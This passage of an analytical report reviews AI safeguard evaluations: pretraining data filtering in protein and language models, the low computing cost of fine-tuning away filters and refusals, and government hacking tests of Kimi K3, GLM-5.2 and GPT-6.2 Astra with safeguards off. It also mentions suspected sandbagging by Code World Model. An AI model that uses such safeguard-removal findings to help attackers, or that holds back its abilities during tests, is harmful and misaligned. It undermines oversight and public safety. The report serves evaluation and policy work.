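Maiwald and his colleagues at AISI and elsewhere avoided this problem by training both versions themselves. They trained models with the ESM-2 design from scratch, with and without viral proteins, in five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the data. The narrowest removed only proteins from virus families that infect humans, which made up 0.11%. They then tested the models on filling in hidden amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), ranking mutations, and predicting which parts of a folded protein touch.

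In the largest model, filtering lowered the average correlation on viral mutations by 0.124 and the accuracy of contact predictions for viral proteins by 2.8 percentage points. In the 650-million-weight model, the broadest filter cut the probability assigned to the correct amino acid in a viral protein by about 15% on average. That probability changed by less than 1% for non-viral proteins at every model size, so filtering mainly affected viral proteins.

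Filtering hurt larger models more because, without it, they were better at ranking viral mutations. From the smallest model size to the largest, scores on viral mutations rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. Scores on non-viral mutations rose by about 0.23 in both cases. Below 650 million weights, filtering had no significant effect on mutation ranking.

The averages hide large differences between viruses. Only 6 of the 31 viral mutation tests covered retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but scores on those tests fell by 0.342 on average, which accounts for more than half of the total loss. Scores on nine tests from the influenza family fell by an average of 0.018. A developer who quoted only the overall average would badly mislead readers about how the filter affected influenza predictions.

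The team then trained the filtered models on the viral proteins left out of their original training. At every model size, average performance on filling in amino acids and ranking mutations returned to the unfiltered level. Restoring the largest model's ability to fill in amino acids was the most expensive case, taking 12 to 20 hours on one H100, or $47 to $79. Restoring its ability to rank mutations would cost about $16 to $23 at the same prices. Recovery never took more than about 0.4% as many tokens as the original training.

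Performance recovered on average, but not on every test. On a second set of 45 viral mutation tests, some scores remained below the unfiltered model's, by up to 0.136. An attacker interested in one particular virus might therefore get less help from the model than the average suggests.

Harmless training also restored part of the skill. When the team trained the largest filtered model to predict mutations in non-viral proteins, which the filter had allowed, the model closed 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also improved with this training and stayed 0.091 ahead. Still, a laboratory adapting such a model for ordinary research could unintentionally weaken the safeguard, much as harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals.

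AISI's summary describes filtering as "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". That seems fair for these models, although the paper's own term is "moderately effective". The effect might have been larger with longer training, because the team trained for less than a third of the steps used for the original ESM-2. The cost of recovery could also be lower than the published figures, since the team tried only one general approach. Like BioRiskEval, the study measures skill with viral proteins, and nobody has yet worked out how much danger a given level of skill implies.

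Maiwald and colleagues suggest that recovery could become a substantial obstacle in much larger models, because its cost rose with size. The cost would have to rise steeply for that to happen. If it grew with the square of the number of weights, which is faster than it grew between the two largest models, restoring a model with 30 billion weights would still cost at most about $7,900, and the cost would reach $1 million only for a model with more than 300 billion weights.

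### Deep Ignorance

A year earlier, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) had reported much more hopeful results for language models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter discarded 8% to 10% of the training documents to remove material related to biological threats.

The team measured the result with the biology part of WMDP, the multiple-choice benchmark that FAR.AI used for Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. They found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models scored at about chance on that second version, with no visible loss of general knowledge.

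The unfiltered model was not very knowledgeable either. The team trained it only until it reached about 50% on the ordinary benchmark, where Llama 3.1 405B scores 85%. The study is a clean test of filtering, but in a model that had little dangerous knowledge even without filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge back into the models. Safeguards that developers add after the main training usually fail within several hundred steps of further training, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a technique meant to scramble a finished model's processing of harmful material.

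In a press release from the University of Oxford (2025), Casper said the resulting model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after attempts at further training. The paper is more cautious, and states that 10,000 steps is not many in absolute terms, that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more, and that a better attack might succeed in fewer steps.

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such training run costs about $50, and that undoing the safeguard would cost less than $100. Their estimate assumes that the model recovers the knowledge at 10,000 steps, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present 10,000 steps as the most training they tested the model's resistance against. On either reading, the experiment shows resistance to someone who spends about $50 on computing, but not what would happen if they spent $5,000.

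The two studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant because it lasts more than ten times as long as the alternatives, while Maiwald and colleagues call it not durable because undoing it is well within an attacker's resources. For a worst-case claim, the relevant comparison is with the attacker's resources.

Another weakness of filtering is that language models can still use information someone gives them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and supplied a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both further training and supplied passages together. The team argues that if the information is easy to find, the uplift would be small because a person could look it up without the model. That is plausible for single facts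 but less convincing for harder problems. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices did far better with models and the internet than with the internet alone, although those models also had knowledge from their training.

### Reduced biology data in gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues report that OpenAI removed harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from gpt-oss's training data and separately cut several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the halving mattered, they compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o4-mini, which performs similarly on general tests and whose biology data had not been halved. After they removed both models' refusals in the same way, the models did about equally well in biology.

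A model trained on 50 mentions of a fact instead of 100 will probably still learn it, so the result of halving does not conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter tried to remove the subject entirely. An Anthropic experiment falls between the two. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) used a classifier to remove information about weapons of mass destruction, and the models' accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities, measured relative to chance, fell by 33%. The effect of filtering can evidently range from almost nothing to near-total ignorance, so a developer who claims to have filtered the data ought to publish the scores from before and after.

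Wallace and colleagues also conclude that attackers may gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology text. The comparison supports this for text like the material OpenAI halved. The support is much weaker for the hazardous documents OpenAI removed, because halving one kind of text does not show what adding another would do. OpenAI's worst-case claim does not depend on the filter, so the filter's lack of visible effect does not contradict that claim.

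### How much harder recovery is than removing refusals

The table compares computing costs, using $4 per H100-hour for Evo 2 and about $50 per 10,000 steps for the 6.9-billion-weight models. The costs for Evo 2 and circuit breaking are calculated from the published times and step counts.

| Model | Safeguard | What further training achieved | Computing cost | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Refusal training | Removed most refusals | Under $2.50 | Volkov |
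| Language model, 6.9B | Circuit breaking and similar methods | Usually defeats them within several hundred steps | A few dollars at most | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Language model, 6.9B | Filtering | Reached the limit of the resistance tested | About $50 | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Protein model, 3B | Filtering | Matched the unfiltered model on average | $16 to $79 | Maiwald and colleagues |
| Evo 2, 7B | Filtering | Predicted a held-back species as well as harmless DNA | About $3 | Wei and colleagues |
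| Evo 2, 7B | Filtering | Nearly matched ESM-2 on mutations | About $116 | Wei and colleagues |

The figures understate the advantage of filtering because the Llama model is ten times the size of the filtered model. The computing needed per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so the *Deep Ignorance* training would cost about $500 on a model as large as Llama 3 70B, 200 times what Volkov spent to remove the refusals.

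The attacker OpenAI assumed could still easily afford this sum, and so could many private individuals. Data and skill are more serious obstacles. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material on a truly hazardous subject could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable help from experts. This would stop a casual attacker but not a well-funded one.

Most of the relevant data for protein models is already public, but Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in controlling access to data because their models learned about a virus family mainly from that family's own proteins. Evo 2's poor results on held-back genera are consistent with this. Such controls could work for unpublished sequences, but they would come too late for the viruses that the developers of Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out.

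## Evaluations of 2026 models with safeguards absent or switched off

Protein models have no refusals to remove, and the strongest open-weight language models of 2026 seldom refuse to take part in hacking tests. Government evaluators have therefore been able to estimate these language models' hacking ability without first removing their safeguards.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. In between, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) call their results preliminary because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited them to a small selection of tests.

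One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. The model tries to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each milestone it reaches. The most serious milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The other was the simulated attack on a company network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2, the leading open model of June 2026. The table combines the agencies' results with the more exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

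| Model | ExploitBench score (%) | Flaws taken to full code execution | Average step reached in the network attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4 | 0 of 41 | 11 of 32 |
| Leading US closed models, average | 76.2 | 20 of 41 | 28.5 of 32 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven. The one success shows that K3 can do it, but ten attempts are too few to estimate its success rate precisely. The true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

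If K3 succeeds 10% of the time and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 22 attempts has a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. AISI paid roughly $85 for a run of the same maximum length with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and 22 attempts at that price would cost less than $1,900. But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its builders had deliberately left a path through it. UK AISI / CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

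### When removing refusals adds nothing

K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting any of this. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the tasks in a test and would succeed at a share *a* of those if it tried. Removing its refusals then raises its score by

*r* × *a*,

which cannot exceed *r*. When *r* is close to zero, a stripped copy should score about the same as the released model. It might do better if the released model holds back without openly refusing, as Meta suspected of Code World Model.

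The value of *r* depends heavily on the kind of request. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious requests, even when testers used a public jailbreak. It refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which call for a working attack but state no malicious purpose. The released Llama 3.1 agents showed a similar contrast between chat and action. Most of GLM-5.2's hacking ability was already available to anyone who left out the motive, so a tester who looked only at its chat refusals would overestimate how much ability removing them would release.

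### Closed models with their filters off

For the K3 comparison, the agencies disabled the US models' system-level safeguards, such as external filters. If the safeguards had stayed on, blocked attempts would have lowered the US models' scores and made K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

The scores therefore approximate the capabilities of both K3 and the US models, though the US models may still have refused some tasks. In its GLM-5.2 study, CAISI left every model's refusal training in place, and the K3 assessment likewise mentions disabling only the system-level safeguards. Any refusals by the US models would mean K3 was further behind than the scores suggest.

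Testing models with safeguards absent or switched off is a good way to compare their ability, but it does not reliably show which model an attacker would choose. The public versions of the US models have their filters on, so the 76.2% score comes from a configuration that ordinary users cannot get. K3 could be more useful to an attacker despite scoring 44 points lower.

K3 might also have more room to improve than one would expect from its score. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained it largely on text generated by Anthropic's Claude, whose filters block advanced hacking requests. A US government adviser had accused Moonshot of copying Claude in this way. If this explanation is right, K3 is weak at hacking partly because its training data contained few good examples, and an attacker who supplied some might improve it considerably. But the explanation is speculative and rests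 on an allegation, and only further training would test it.

### What Moonshot claimed

On its description page for Kimi K3, Moonshot AI presents the release as "making frontier intelligence openly available". This is a claim about capability. If "frontier" means level with the best closed models, the agencies' results contradict the claim for hacking. Moonshot does not seem to have made a worst-case claim for K3.

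Moonshot was more specific about the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the model's training and aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, so it failed twice as often. It still did better than its predecessor.

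Further training is the usual way to test data filtering, and it might easily restore the missing skill. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the new model is built on the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. If so, the filtering may not have removed what the base had already learned about hacking. Maier also notes that outsiders could not check the figures until Moonshot published the weights, which it had promised to do by 4 November.

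Even if the filtering lasts, Moonshot's aim is modest. The "absolute frontier" includes closed models, so an open model could be far more dangerous than every earlier open model without extending it.

### How far open models trail

AISI measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on short hacking tasks and by almost seven on the simulated network attack, where it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5. AISI therefore estimates the current lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

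Estimates vary with the model and the subject. The table includes CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4-Pro, taken from Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

| Evaluator | Open model | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
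| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking overall | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General ability | 8 |

AISI thinks its set-up slightly underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also warns that the estimate does not predict how soon open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. K3 had not caught up by July. GPT-5.5 scored 40.7% on ExploitBench in CAISI's GLM-5.2 study, 8.5 points above K3's later score. The comparison is rough, because GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports, but that variation alone probably doesn't explain the 8.5-point gap.

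Closed models come with filters, monitoring and the possibility of banning users, which open weights lack. A developer can overlook this difference and argue that its open model adds little because closed models could do the same things a few months earlier. A shorter lag between closed and open models makes that argument sound better. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without the safeguards.

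Suppose defenders need nine months to fix the weaknesses that a new closed model can exploit. If a comparable open model follows eight months after the closed one, the middle of AISI's range for 2025, attackers have one month to use it against those weaknesses. If it follows after five and a half months, the middle of the newer range, they have three and a half months. In this example, the open model's release does more harm when the lag is shorter.

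Marginal risk is better measured against what an attacker can already use, and the best open model is an important part of that. By this standard K3 added something, since it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average and came out only about six weeks later. K3 then raised the baseline for later releases. Reflection, for example, compared Beam with K3 in its trial with novices.

### GPT-6.2 Astra, with a variant from the developer

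The developer of a closed model can give outside testers access to a version without safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes this for the OpenAI model released in November 2026. OpenAI supplied the same underlying model both with full safeguards and with only the external biology filters switched off. It also supplied an unreleased "railfree" variant without those filters or the model's own biological safeguards.

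Tests of the variants exposed a weakness in the model's refusal training that tests of the finished product would have missed because the filters masked it. SecureBio measured whether the model would help someone get round the screening that DNA manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The model refused every request with full safeguards but only 2.1% with the filters off, whereas earlier OpenAI models had refused all such requests with the filters off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused 100% with the filters off.

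The railfree variant refused none of the requests and scored 69.8% on the task. The equivalent variant of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model, scored slightly higher, at 72.8%.

On SecureBio's virology troubleshooting test, four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between about 59% and 62%, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio excludes refused questions from these scores so that refusals don't count as wrong answers, but this can overstate a model's ability if it refuses harder questions. For example, suppose a model could answer 50 of 100 questions correctly but refuses 20 of the hardest, including 5 it would have got right. It then scores 45 out of 80, or 56%, instead of 50%. Testing a variant that never refuses avoids this error.

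### What each arrangement can verify

A developer's variant is probably better made than an outsider's, since the developer has the original training tools and knows how it taught the model to refuse. The developer can also have the variant tested while there is still time to act on the results. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, and OpenAI changed the model in that time.

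The evaluator still has to trust the developer on some points. SecureBio could see that the railfree variant did not refuse, but it could not independently confirm that the variant was otherwise identical to the model the public would get, or that removing the safeguards had not damaged it. SecureBio does not mention training the variant further, so its scores are not a worst-case estimate. Nobody else can repeat the tests without OpenAI's permission. Under its own rules, SecureBio chooses its methods and commits to reporting publicly when its access was inadequate, which reduces some of these problems.

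Outside evaluators can remove safeguards from an open-weight model without asking the developer. TechInformed reports that Moonshot has since released K3's weights under a licence that permits modification. A second team could therefore check an outside evaluator's results by starting from the same files. The evaluator would still have to rule out leftover refusals and damage to the model, which is harder without the developer's tools.

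Hardware is a further obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up about 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to four bits each. Holding them would take at least 18 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, whereas the larger gpt-oss model can run on one. Fine-tuning K3 would require even more processors.

The developer's variant also has an advantage in timing. If outsiders had found a fault like GPT-6.2 Astra's in K3 after its release, Moonshot could have corrected later versions but not the copies people had already downloaded. A developer could avoid this problem by giving evaluators the weights before release and letting them modify the model.

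AISI had said it would test K3 once the weights were public. By late November, four months later, its public list of work showed no follow-up. The nearest substitute is a small independent audit, *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026), which compared Moonshot's hosted service with the released weights running elsewhere without Moonshot's filter. This could help separate the filter's refusals from the model's own, but reasoning was on for the hosted service and off for the released weights, so the filter may not explain every difference. Agarwal used the official weights, with their refusal training intact.

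### The gap in biology and chemistry

No government body appears to have published an evaluation of the biological or chemical weapons capability of an open-weight language model with its safeguards removed. CAISI came close with GLM-5.2. It downloaded the weights, ran the model on its own servers and reproduced some of the developer's published scores to check that the set-up worked. But it did not remove the model's refusals, and its biology test measured how often and in how much detail the model answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right. CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

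An earlier CAISI evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking covered hacking, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. AISI's closest published work is its study of filtered protein models. Governments may have run more relevant tests in private. They have good reason not to publish hazardous details, but publishing only a score would reveal much less.

The gap matters because removing refusals could change more in biology than it does in hacking. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* tests 52 models on 542 expert-written questions. The most cautious closed models refused almost all of the dangerous questions, while the best open model refused less than half. These figures measure only compliance, but they show that some open models still have biology refusals that could be removed. In Reflection's test, K3 refused up to 36% of high-risk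 biology requests. If a version of that test graded the answers and gave no credit for refusals, removing them could raise K3's score by up to 36 points, or by almost nothing if K3 did not know the answers.
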